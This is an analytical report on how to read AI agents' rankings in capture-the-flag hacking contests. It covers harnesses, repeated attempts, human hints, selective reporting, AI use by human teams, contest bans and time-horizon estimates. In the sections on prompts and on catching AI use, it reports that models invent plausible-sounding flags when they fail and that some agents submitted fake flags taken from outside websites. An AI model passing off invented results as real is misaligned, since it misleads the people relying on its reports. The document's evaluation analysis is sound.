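Other 2026 results with "DEF CON" in the headline can also mislead. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle security company, announced that its researchers had used AI agents to win a contest at DEF CON in August, solving every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours. This was the Car Hacking Village contest, a separate event at the same conference, and people directed the agents.

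An AI entry played in an expert final at Codegate in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the Codegate Security Forum developed it, and it took part as a special guest, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). More than 3,300 people from 88 countries had entered the competition. The AI entry came 18th in the general division, and observers still saw it as behind people in strategy and judgement on complex problems, according to 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, on the South Korean news site Newsway. Its human opponents had qualified for the final, so 18th place there may reflect more skill than a much better percentile in an open field.

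Tests with new challenges also suggest that agents still hit a limit. According to Shapira's summary, CTFusion tested three models in two harnesses. The agents solved, on average, 14.4% of the older, public challenges in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of those at five live contests. The live challenges may have been harder, but the models also couldn't have seen their solutions beforehand.

Shapira also describes a 2026 paper, *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs: A Second Look*, which tested several kinds of agent on 30 new web challenges. The best agents solved 19. More elaborate agents, with separate components for planning and checking, were cheaper and more consistent but solved no more than 19. On seven of the challenges, no agent found the weakness it was supposed to exploit.

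## What stands behind an AI entry: harness, attempts, human help and selection

The number of challenges an AI entry solves depends on their difficulty, the model's ability, and whether the harness lets the model act on what it works out. The operators also decide how many attempts the model gets, and some also help it. The entry's rank reflects all of these factors, so crediting it to the model alone can be misleading.

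### Agents that could not connect

Palisade's three agents ranked between 2,496th and 3,199th at Cyber Apocalypse. Petrov and Volkov blame the harness, which wasn't designed for challenges involving external machines, and two thirds of the 62 challenges were of this kind. In these challenges, the vulnerable program and the real flag are on the organisers' server, so an agent that finds the weakness and writes a working attack still scores nothing if it can't send the attack to the server.

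That left about 21 challenges within the agents' reach. CAI finished 859th with 20 solves, so an agent that solved all 21 would probably have finished near CAI. Because of the harness, the agents could not have placed much better than the top 10% of registered teams. They also failed most of the challenges they could reach, but 2,496th place is still very weak evidence about Claude, the model used by the best of the three agents.

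Better harnesses have also produced large gains on benchmarks. Petrov and Volkov cite a Meta test with reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption, which Google's Project Zero raised to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. Palisade went from a published 40% on InterCode-CTF to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov name GPT-4o as the model for both InterCode-CTF figures, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so a newer model probably accounts for some of that gain.

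### Seventeen hours or 500

Development effort varied widely at AI vs. Humans. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, while an individual entrant called imperturbable spent 17. Both were among the teams tied on 19 solves; CAI placed 20th and imperturbable 33rd.

The 17 hours went into adapting EnIGMA, a research agent for CTFs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Most of the changes were to the prompts, which told the model to inspect a challenge carefully before choosing a strategy, recommended tools it could use more easily, and discouraged it from guessing plausible-sounding flags. Palisade did even less to its own Claude Code agent, giving the standard product only a prompt about solving CTFs. That agent came 21st, one place behind CAI.

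The 13-place gap is not a fair measure of what the other 483 hours achieved. The 17 hours don't include the work that went into EnIGMA and Claude Code, and CAI is a general framework that its developers also use outside contests. The challenges were also too easy to show much difference between harnesses. Once an entry has solved 19 out of 20, a better harness can improve little except its speed. At Cyber Apocalypse, which had more varied challenges, CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five.

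### Twelve AI entries at a campus contest

These comparisons mix the effects of harness, model and operator. Tang and colleagues, from IBM and the university William & Mary, separated them better in a study published in February 2026. They held a live 24-hour contest on campus with 17 new challenges written with help from a security firm. Nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, six medium ones 500 and two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

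The contest had 95 players and 43 teams, with the team count inferred from the published solve rates. Of the 41 players who joined the study, 36 had played in four or fewer contests before. These 41 could use a chat assistant with the same Claude models that the agents used.

The researchers tested four harnesses with three models each. Two harnesses, from New York University and the Cybench project, were built for CTFs. The others were Claude Code and a proprietary agent that had been among the best at NeuroGrid. Each entry had up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the limits were $3, $5 and $10.

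The table gives each entry's points, with its number of solves in brackets.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 4,900 (12) | 4,300 (10) | 1,100 (3) |
| Claude Code | 4,600 (11) | 3,500 (8) | 1,100 (3) |
| NYU agent | 3,000 (7) | 1,400 (4) | 1,100 (3) |
| Cybench agent | 900 (3) | 600 (2) | 300 (1) |

The best entry would have come second on the human scoreboard, in the top 5% of 43 teams. The same harness scored only 1,100 points with Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model. (The paper's appendix credits the NYU agent with 4,300 points at best, but its solves add up to 3,000.)

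Tang and colleagues conclude that the model sets the upper limit on an agent's score. The results support this for Haiku, which scored no more than 1,100 points with any harness. But a good result needed a good harness as well as a strong model, and with Sonnet the harness mattered just as much. The proprietary agent scored 3,800 points less with Haiku than with Sonnet, and Sonnet scored 4,000 points less in Cybench's agent than in the proprietary one.

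The two strongest harnesses let the model type commands directly and install whatever tools it needed. The NYU and Cybench agents restricted the model to a fixed set of tools or to custom commands, such as a special function for reading a file instead of the usual Unix command. The proprietary agent's developers think models do better with ordinary commands because they saw so many in training.

The comparison between harnesses wasn't completely even. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 GB of memory, while Claude Code and the NYU agent ran on a virtual machine with eight cores and 7.4 GB. For Claude Code, the researchers tried six prompts and reported the best. Some of the prompts differed only slightly, for example by adding "Beware of pitfalls!" or asking the model not to give up too early.

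### What the best entry cost

The paper gives the best entry's API cost (the fee for using the model) as $96.32 in the introduction and $95.32 in the results. The second figure is probably correct, because the average costs per challenge in each category add up to about $95.30. But the averages by difficulty level add up to only about $77, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

Most of the money seems to have gone on failed challenges. Using all three attempts with Sonnet would cost $18 per challenge. The best entry failed five challenges, which would cost $90 and leave only about $5 for the 12 it solved. The category averages fit this well, since the three cryptography challenges, all solved, cost about 60 cents in total.

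The running time is less clear. Tang and colleagues say the entry reached 4,900 points in roughly four hours, but the average times in their tables add up to 14.7 hours. Perhaps the four hours exclude the challenges the entry failed. Both times fit within the 24-hour contest, but the speed advantage is much smaller if 14.7 hours is right.

### Where the agents did better and worse than people

Tang and colleagues also compare the share of human teams that solved each challenge with the share of AI entries that did. Their figures for whole categories are mostly sums of the gaps on individual challenges, which makes the gap look larger in categories with more challenges. The average gap per challenge is easier to compare across categories.

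| Category | Challenges | Human teams | AI entries | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% | +14 |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% | +11 |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% | +11 |
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% | +3 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% | −3 |

Cryptography was the agents' best category because many challenges only required reading a file, writing a program and running it. Four entries solved all three challenges. In forensics, agents could repeat simple steps on a damaged file much faster than a person could. Reverse engineering was the only category where human teams did better on average, and it often required several tools and many dependent steps.

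There are too few challenges for these gaps to show much about whole categories. Web has the largest gap in the agents' favour, but that gap comes from two challenges that most agents and most people failed. The AI averages also include all the weak entries, while the best entry solved two of the three reverse engineering challenges, far above the human average.

AI and human results differed more on individual challenges than across categories. Eleven of the 12 AI entries solved one logic challenge that 44% of human teams solved, but only four solved the cryptography challenge that people found easiest, which 63% of human teams solved.

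### Loops and missing tools

In many of their failures, the agents got stuck in loops. In a coding challenge, Claude Code misunderstood the task, wrote a program that failed, and kept rewriting the same logic in slightly different code until it ran out of time. Agents with Haiku often reread the challenge and started again, losing their earlier progress.

Other failures came from tools that didn't support what the challenge required. The NYU agent failed the web challenges partly because its network tool couldn't maintain an interactive session. In a reverse engineering challenge, the proprietary agent needed to run a program with a graphical window, but its environment had no display. The agent spent its whole budget trying to start the program.

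Tang and colleagues write that problems with the environment don't appear to have affected how well the agents performed, but their own examples contradict this. They say such problems were the reason no agent got further on the hardest challenge they examined. The scores therefore underestimate, by an unknown amount, what the models could have done with a better setup.

### From second place to first with a little help

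The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700, higher than any human team's.

One of these was the challenge with the graphical window. A person with reverse engineering experience told the agent to stop trying to run the program and study its code instead. They also gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent then discovered that it had to reproduce thousands of random numbers to recover the flag, and succeeded.

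This is good evidence that a small amount of expert help can get an agent past an obstacle. First place is harder to defend as a contest result. The developers already knew which five challenges the agent had failed and could see where it had gone wrong, and the human teams didn't get a second session. The score also reflects a specialist's judgement as well as the agent's work.

### How autonomous the entries were

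Developers describe very different arrangements as autonomous. Petrov and Volkov say the AI vs. Humans contest pitted "fully autonomous AI agents" against people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who ran the best of those agents, describe its setup in the contest as mostly autonomous with minimal human supervision. They also call fully autonomous security systems premature, and say that human intervention helps particularly with difficult cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, which were the contest's two categories.

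The human supervision probably didn't affect how many challenges CAI solved, because Claude solved the same 19 by itself after Anthropic's researcher started it with a script. But help could have made CAI faster, and speed decided its place among the tied teams.

The table compares what people did for several entries.

| Entry | What people did |
|---|---|
| Claude at AI vs. Humans | Started a script and left it running |
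| CAI at AI vs. Humans | Supervised it, to an unspecified extent |
| CAI at Dragos | Fetched challenges, submitted flags and gave minimal hints |
| 0ca's agents at NeuroGrid | Restarted and encouraged them, and changed models and harnesses |
| Proprietary agent's second session on campus | Redirected its work and supplied a missing file |

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* states that CAI was not fully autonomous in the Dragos contest. The operators also sometimes used other companies' models alongside the company's own, so CAI's rank there isn't the result of a single model either. A later paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describes an automatic version of this, in which CAI switches to another model for a few steps when its own becomes uncertain.

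0ca, who finished fifth at NeuroGrid, writes that the agents worked "without any manual intervention" and calls the human role purely supervisory. But when Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex gave up, 0ca encouraged them to try something else. One of the five phases of play described in the account is titled "Human-in-the-Loop".

0ca's entry shows how much an operator's decisions can affect a score. 0ca began with a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, in the BoxPwnr harness and solved eight of the 36 challenges. Stronger models in the same harness solved ten more. Switching to the coding tool Cursor added five, Claude Code added three (one of them only partly), and Codex added four on the last day. The free model might have solved a few more with extra time, but an entry that used only that model would have finished far lower.

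A person who restarts an agent or tells it to keep trying adds little that the developers couldn't automate with a script. But a hint from someone who recognises a dead end adds knowledge of security. If an entry needed hints, its rank doesn't show what a user without that knowledge could achieve with the same agent.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose four levels of autonomy, based on whether a tool can plan, scan, exploit and fix weaknesses. The levels don't reflect how often a person steps in, so an agent that needs constant correction could reach the top level. A log of human messages during the contest would be more useful for interpreting a rank.

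### Attempts and parallel copies

An AI entry can make many attempts at a challenge and submit a flag if any of them succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 27% with three attempts and 96% with 30. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent often repeats its mistakes. Human teams can also try again, but they tire, while the main limit on an AI entry is its budget. An AI entry's solve count is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

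Operators can also run several copies of an agent on different challenges at once. 0ca used six cloud machines at NeuroGrid and later regretted not running one copy per challenge in each of four harnesses, or 144 agents for 36 challenges. All 144 would still have counted as one entry on the scoreboard. By comparison, teams at Cyber Apocalypse averaged 2.3 people, and the Airbnb contest allowed no more than five.

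Running copies of an agent in parallel is a fair advantage when the question is how quickly an organisation could attack or defend a system, because running more copies is much easier than hiring more experts, but it is unfair when comparing a model's skill with a person's. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up the agents' running times as if they had worked on one challenge after another, so their best entry didn't need parallel copies to reach 4,900 points.

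Some comparisons assume parallel work for the AI but not for people. Across 11 of Hack The Box's "machine" tasks, the first human solvers were faster overall than CAI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless suggest that copies of CAI running in parallel could finish all 11 in six hours, "much faster" than people. But six hours is CAI's time on its slowest machine. If a different person had worked on each machine, the human solvers would have finished in about six hours and 16 minutes, their own slowest time.

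### The best of several entries

The "best AI team" in a contest is the maximum of several results. This matters because even a group of ordinary teams will usually include one that does well. If someone picks n teams at random from N ranked teams, the expected place of the best one is:

(N + 1) / (n + 1)

The table compares the AI entries in Palisade's two events with the average results for the same number of randomly chosen active teams.

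| Contest | Group | Best rank | Median rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | Seven AI entries | 20 | 33 | 66 |
| AI vs. Humans | Seven random active teams | 20 | 80 | 139 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | Four AI entries | 859 | 2,725 | 3,199 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | Four random active teams | 799 | 1,998 | 3,196 |

CAI's 20th place at AI vs. Humans is what the best of seven randomly chosen active teams would achieve on average. Its place at Cyber Apocalypse is slightly worse than the best of four would achieve. So neither result by itself shows that the AI entries were better than ordinary active teams.

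In AI vs. Humans, the AI entries did well as a group. The median entry was in the top 21% of active teams, and the worst was in the top 42%. Seven teams picked at random would all finish in the top 42% only about once in 550 draws. At Cyber Apocalypse, the median entry was only in the top 68%. However, three of the four entries there had Palisade's connection problem, and CAI stopped after three hours, so this median isn't a good estimate of how AI agents perform in general.

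Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that "the AI teams" ranked in the top 5% and top 10%. Only CAI came close to either figure at Cyber Apocalypse, and it was the only AI entry in the top 5% at AI vs. Humans, even among registered teams. Readers could easily take the plural to mean that AI teams typically did this well.

The campus study has an even wider spread. Autonomous agents came second, according to its abstract, but the median of the 12 entries was 1,250 points and the worst scored 300. The median entry solved 3.5 challenges, fewer than the average human team's 4.3. However, the researchers deliberately included weak combinations, so the median isn't a good guide to what a serious competitor would enter.

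Reporting the maximum makes sense if the question is how much anyone can get out of current models, as Palisade's was, because one strong entry is enough to answer it. People who build their own agent may not match the best one, so the median is usually a better guide to what they should expect, as long as the entries resemble their own.

### Which contests get entered and reported

Developers also choose where their agents compete. Palisade invited security startups and expected them to welcome the chance to advertise that their agents outperform some percentage of people, but most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest these companies may not need public results, or may prefer to prove themselves through programmes that pay for reports of real security flaws. A company that expected an embarrassing result would also have a reason not to enter.

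If the strongest companies stay away, the best result understates what AI can do, while the absence of weak agents makes the typical result look better. Palisade invited all the AI teams from AI vs. Humans to Cyber Apocalypse a week later, but only CAI and Palisade itself took part. Three of the four teams that dropped out had solved at least 18 of 20 challenges at the first event, so the AI field at the second was probably weaker.

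Developers also select which results to publish. Anthropic lists seven contests, including two in which Claude solved nothing, and says these are all the ones Claude had entered by then. Readers can therefore easily check its summary that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which happened in three of the seven. If Anthropic had published only the picoCTF result, readers would have seen a top 3% finish and nothing about the other six contests.

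Alias Robotics reports five contests under the name "the 2025 CTF circuit". The list doesn't show whether CAI also competed elsewhere, and the company's headline average uses CAI's peak rank in each contest. To judge how selective such a record is, a reader needs the number of contests entered, the number of entries in each, and the final result of every one.

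## When the human teams also use AI

A percentile compares an AI entry with human teams, and by 2026 many of those teams were running similar agents themselves. An AI entry can therefore rank lower without performing any worse.

Some human teams were also using AI in early 2025. At BSidesSF that year, Include Security's tester looked around the room and saw ChatGPT open in front of almost half the players. It could solve the easy challenges, which gave players more time for the hard ones. A year later, agents could solve nearly all the challenges.

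### Agent accounts at the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

The most detailed count of agents on human teams comes from Hack The Box's yearly contest for company teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 designated agent accounts across 54 teams in 2026. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points.

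Teams with agents were concentrated near the top. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an agent account (68%), compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%). Another 21 teams with agents finished outside the top 100.

ITPro quotes the company's researchers as saying that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better". Strong teams may be more likely to build and register an agent. Team size could also matter. A team could have from one to 30 players, according to Hack The Box's *HTB Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2026 is here!* (2026), and a team of 30 has more people who might set up an agent.

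The figures also include only the agents that teams labeled as agents. If a player runs an agent on a laptop and submits the flag from a personal account, the flag counts as human work. So the 4.6% is better read as a minimum for AI's share of the points, and the eight teams in the top 25 without an agent account may also have used AI.

Hack The Box compares the last three years of the contest:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
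|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve, from the start of the contest | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The median fell and full clears rose mostly at different times, so agents may not explain both changes. About 80% of the drop in the median came between 2024 and 2025, before the models that players describe as the turning point. Most of the rise in full clears came a year later, which fits the arrival of capable agents much better.

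The contest also changed. The 2025 edition had more than 40 challenges and ran from 23 to 27 May, according to Hack The Box's *Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition had more than 50 challenges and ran about a day longer. Hack The Box, which sells training for both people and AI agents, says other things changed too, including preparation, tooling and the mix of competitors, but it still calls AI a leading accelerator.

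### Fifty perfect scores at picoCTF

The change at picoCTF was more abrupt. Kearns and colleagues compare the teams in 6th to 50th place over six years, and the points gap between 1st and 50th.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Gap between 1st and 50th | Finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 points | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 points | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 points | 4% |
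| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 points | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 points | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 points | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell to five minutes, from about 40 minutes in each of the two previous years.

One team with a good agent is enough to produce a fast first solve, but the rest of the field improved too. The average solve rate for hard challenges roughly tripled, to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in the earlier years that Kearns and colleagues treat as typical.

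The researchers couldn't see which tools people used, so they inferred the role of AI by ruling out other explanations. They report that the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked flags usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came within minutes of the opening and included teams at the top of the scoreboard.

Their argument against a more talented field is less convincing. They say that talent would have raised everyone's results, whereas returning players improved less than before. But talented newcomers would also push returning players down the ranking. The speed of the change is better evidence, because it's hard to see how so many stronger students could have arrived in a single year.

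The data on returning players also show how a stronger field affects percentiles. Of the players whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suspect that some players relied on AI and learned less, though they also mention the stronger field and a broader mix of participants. The second group was almost five times as large as the first, so the two may not be alike. Still, a player can learn a good deal in a year and rank lower because newcomers are using agents.

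### What a $100 subscription was worth at BSidesSF

Include Security's account of BSidesSF in March 2026 describes how a team competes with agents. A tester set up a virtual machine with many security tools and wrote a script, with AI help, to download the challenges. The tester then ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in a separate terminal window for each challenge, using a one-line prompt to solve it and keep track of progress. The tester moved between the windows, sometimes redirecting an agent, and worked on a few interesting challenges by hand. The weekly limit on a $100-a-month subscription was just enough for the contest.

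The tester came 5th in 2025 playing alone, and estimates a finish of about 75th in 2026 without AI. Include Security's team actually came 17th. In a field of 688, 17th place is in the top 2.5% and 75th is in the top 10.9%. According to CTFtime, the team in 75th place had 3,379 points, a little over half of Include Security's 6,065. The estimate is one person's guess, but comparisons of the same player with and without AI are rare.

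Teams needed more automation to finish higher. According to the company, the top ten teams had automated the whole process, and most challenges were solved within minutes of release. Their software monitored the contest site for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted a flag as soon as an agent found one. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models against each challenge at once. A small, fast model handled the easiest challenges while a slower one reasoned for longer, and a coordinating model passed useful findings between them. Shapira reports that each model worked in its own isolated environment with the tools already installed.

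Using an agent didn't guarantee a high place. Some team names on the CTFtime scoreboard suggest that the teams used agents. A team called BoxPwnr, after the harness that 0ca used at NeuroGrid, came 37th. "claude code" came 143rd with a third of the maximum score, and "crazy-llmbot" came 226th. A name doesn't prove what a team used, but if these teams did run agents, their setups led to very different ranks.

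### Catching AI use

Some organisers have tried to keep agents out. In 2026, RITSEC, a university contest, banned the use of AI to solve challenges. To detect it, the organisers wrote several challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI model almost no time, then looked more closely at teams that solved them too fast. They also asked suspected teams to explain their solutions. People who had done the work usually explained it with enthusiasm, while others sent polished text and scripts that an AI model had evidently written.

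The clearest sign of AI use was a wrong flag. A model that can't solve a challenge sometimes invents a plausible flag, and a careless player submits it. RITSEC based most of its disqualifications on such flags. At picoCTF, Kearns and colleagues report a related failure in which agents found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them. Some of the disqualified players protested that they hadn't meant to cheat, since they didn't know where the agent had got its answer.

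RITSEC's organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the world's 50 highest-ranked teams took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. About 20 teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. In CTFtime reviews, one player complained that the rules were vague and claimed that half of the scoreboard was gone, while another thought the rules were decent but the handling of bans was unprofessional.

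An organiser of BYUCTF, another contest that banned AI, writes in camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) that the banned teams included the first 21 on the scoreboard. Some of the 65 had cheated in ways other than using AI, such as registering a second team to get around guess limits. On most of the banned teams, only one member had broken the rules. The organiser admits that AI use was often hard to prove.

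Bans on this scale change the percentiles of the remaining teams. If a team is 150th of 800, in the top 19%, and the organisers ban 100 teams ahead of it, it becomes 50th of 700, in the top 7%.

Neither contest shows how common AI use was across the whole field. RITSEC's organisers focused on the top of the scoreboard, where agent users are most likely to be. They will have missed people who used AI carefully, checked the flags and learned the solution well enough to explain it. They may also have banned a few innocent teams that couldn't clear themselves. Kabir thinks bans are almost impossible to enforce in open online contests, and these two cases mostly support that, since the organisers spent days on the leading teams and still had to rely on teams making mistakes.

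### Do open scoreboards still measure skill?

Many experienced players think the scoreboard of an open contest no longer measures what it used to. OtterSec argues that it increasingly measures a team's token budget, meaning how much model output the team can pay for. As evidence, the company reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking at every level of event. The tied scores at picoCTF and BSidesSF fit that pattern, though the gap could also narrow because challenges got easier or strong teams left.

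Kabir considers orchestration, meaning setting up and directing many agents, more important. In Kabir's view, teams without agents are playing a slower version of the game. Kabir rejects the comparison with chess, where strong programs have made the game richer, because chess players may not use them during a match. Kabir also does not think a CTF measures skill with AI very well, since most of the software is free to download or easy to generate.

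The charge that contests are "pay-to-win" is strongest for first place, because when 16 teams have the maximum score, more agents and faster machines can decide the winner. The charge is weaker for percentile rankings, because a $100 subscription was enough to reach the top 2.5% at BSidesSF. For most teams, using a good agent at all probably mattered more than how much they spent.

The hardest contests, such as DEF CON and hxp, still separate teams by skill because challenges that agents can't solve decide the winner. Players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that AI still has more trouble with attacks on symmetric ciphers, and with software whose documentation contradicts its code, than with most categories.

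Not all players see AI as a problem either. *CTFs and AI*, by an organiser of the contest Ph0wn, describes a 2026 feedback form in which 80% of answers came from players who were either happy with AI or willing to adapt. Only about 10% said they didn't use it. People who had given up on contests because of AI wouldn't have filled in the form.

A difficult final can still rank ten excellent teams by what their members know, but the ranking of hundreds of teams in an open contest depends partly on their AI agents. An AI entry that places in the top 5% of an open contest may therefore have beaten other people's agents as well as the people themselves.

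### From the top 5% to the top 19%

Suppose 1,000 teams are active in a contest and 50 of them finish ahead of an AI entry. The entry is in the top 5%, with about 950 teams behind it. The next year, the same teams enter and the challenges are equally hard, but 30% of the teams that were behind the AI entry, or 285 teams, now use an agent as good as it is. Luck decides the order among equal agents, so about half of the 285 finish ahead of the AI entry. It now has about 192 teams ahead of it and is in the top 19%, although it solves as many challenges as before.

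In general:

new top x% ≈ p + (100 − p) × a × h

Here p is the AI entry's old percentile, a is the share of teams behind it that adopt an agent, and h is the fraction of those adopters that then finish ahead of it. The table starts from the top 5%.

| Teams that adopt an agent (a) | 20% of them finish ahead | 50% finish ahead | 80% finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
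| 60% | 16.4% | 33.5% | 50.6% |

An estimate that half of the teams using AI will finish ahead of the AI entry may be too low for experienced teams. A team that lets an equally capable agent do the easy challenges and then solves one more by hand will finish ahead every time. The estimate may be too high for beginners, since an agent that lacks the right tools, or has nobody to notice a fake flag, will do worse than a well-prepared entry.

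The same calculation can be applied to the best-known result, CAI's 20th place at AI vs. Humans, where it finished ahead of 133 active human teams. If 30% of those teams had run an agent as good as CAI, and half of that 30% had been faster, CAI would have come 40th. That would have put it in the top 25% of active teams instead of the top 12.7%, and in the top 10% of registered teams instead of the headline 5%.

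When strong teams leave, the effect is the opposite, and the AI entry's percentile improves. Kabir writes that TheHackersCrew and other well-known teams now skip contests, play with fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. If 20 of the 50 leading teams in the example had stopped playing, the AI entry would be in about the top 18% instead of the top 19%. That change is small compared with the effect of the 142 teams that have overtaken the entry.

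Ranks from early 2025 and from 2026 therefore can't be compared directly. An agent in the top 5% in March 2025 and one in the top 19% in 2026 could be equally good. If both finished in the top 5%, the later one probably beat a stronger field, but calculating how much stronger requires a and h, which organisers rarely know.

### Separate tracks, bans and declared use

One remedy is to give teams without agents their own scoreboard. UMassCTF (2026) ran two divisions with identical challenges. The Regular division allowed agents, while the "Old Fashioned" division allowed chatbots for asking questions, writing scripts and debugging, but not agents that take a challenge and return the flag. The Old Fashioned division relied on honour and had no prizes, so that nobody would have a reason to cheat. KalmarCTF offered a similar bracket for teams that used little AI, and several players praised it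 in their CTFtime reviews.

Because both divisions have the same challenges, someone could use an AI entry's solves in the Regular division to work out where it would have placed among the Old Fashioned teams. That would be closer to a comparison with people, but chatbots would still be part of it. Teams also choose their own division, so if the most competitive ones go where the prizes are, the AI entry would look better against the rest than it should.

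On-site contests can apply stricter rules. At LakeCTF's 2026 final, 80 players in ten teams competed for eight hours at the Swiss university EPFL, with no AI allowed. The winners scored 1,843 points, almost three times the last team's 657, according to EPFL (2026). Squid Proxy Lovers, one of the 16 teams with a perfect score at BSidesSF, came seventh with 1,032. The final had different challenges and a much shorter time limit than BSidesSF, which may explain part of the spread. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of LakeCTF's founders, said everyone enjoyed seeing the differences in skill between teams. Several players said the contest was more fun without AI.

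Players can still cheat at an on-site final. LakeCTF lets them use their own computers, and its organisers concede that someone could run a model locally. They banned AI completely, rather than allowing only free models, because a complete ban is clearer and because free models will improve. On-site finals also have few teams, so a percentile from one would be as coarse as those from the collegiate defence contests.

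OtterSec has set aside $100,000 to support new contest formats. In one of its challenges, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to beat the other teams' bots. Players could use AI, but teams with better ideas still won more matches. The company doesn't yet know how to design web or cryptography challenges that work this way. Bot contests like this might separate teams more finely, but an AI entry would still be competing against people using AI.

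Requiring teams to declare their AI use keeps everyone in one contest and records what each team did. In the student contest described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, each solution falls under one of three levels of autonomy: a person working with a model, an agent working alone, or a mixture. Teams must hand in their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions. The organisers check that the flag follows from the recorded steps, and a correct flag without this record earns nothing. Collecting and checking these records takes far more work than keeping a list of agent accounts, and would be hard to do for the 688 teams at BSidesSF.

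Logs can show that a team used an agent, but not that it worked without one. Organisers may not need that proof from every team to interpret a percentile. An anonymous survey of 100 randomly chosen teams would estimate the share that used agents to within about nine percentage points, if the teams answered honestly.

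## Turning a rank into a measure of ability

An AI entry's rank depends on who else entered and how many of them used agents. Measuring the entry's ability requires a comparison that changes less from one contest to the next. Researchers have tried using the time people need for each challenge, the results of a chosen group of people, statistical models of difficulty, and direct matches between entries.

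### How the 50% time horizon works

An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's human time. (A geometric mean gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does.) Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

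P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%.

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of solving a task that takes people 15 minutes, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. These are human times, so the agent might finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

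The horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, the same agent's horizon is 15 minutes instead of 60. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from the models' own results, puts the best models' horizons at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

### Palisade's estimate of one hour

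Petrov and Volkov applied this method to Cyber Apocalypse, where the AI entries had left most challenges unsolved. They measured human time as Hack The Box does, from when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server until the participant submits the flag. They then fitted the curve to the challenges that AI had and hadn't solved. According to The Decoder, the curve crosses 50% at 1.3 hours. Petrov and Volkov give the result as about one hour.

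It isn't clear whose time this hour measures. The text refers to a median participant, but the figure's caption says "top 1% human teams", which would be about 81 of the registered teams or 40 of the active ones. The figure most likely uses the median time within that top 1%. If so, the hour is a strong team's time, and a median participant would need longer.

Petrov and Volkov also varied the share of top teams they counted as experts, and report that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since estimates as far apart as 30 minutes and three hours could meet it.

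Second, only teams that solve a challenge contribute a time. Suppose 100 teams open a hard challenge, ten solve it in a median of two hours, and the other 90 give up after five hours. The recorded human time is two hours, although the median team would have needed more than five. Hard challenges therefore look quicker for people than they are, which shortens the estimated horizon. METR's times have the same limitation, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at its longer tasks succeeded.

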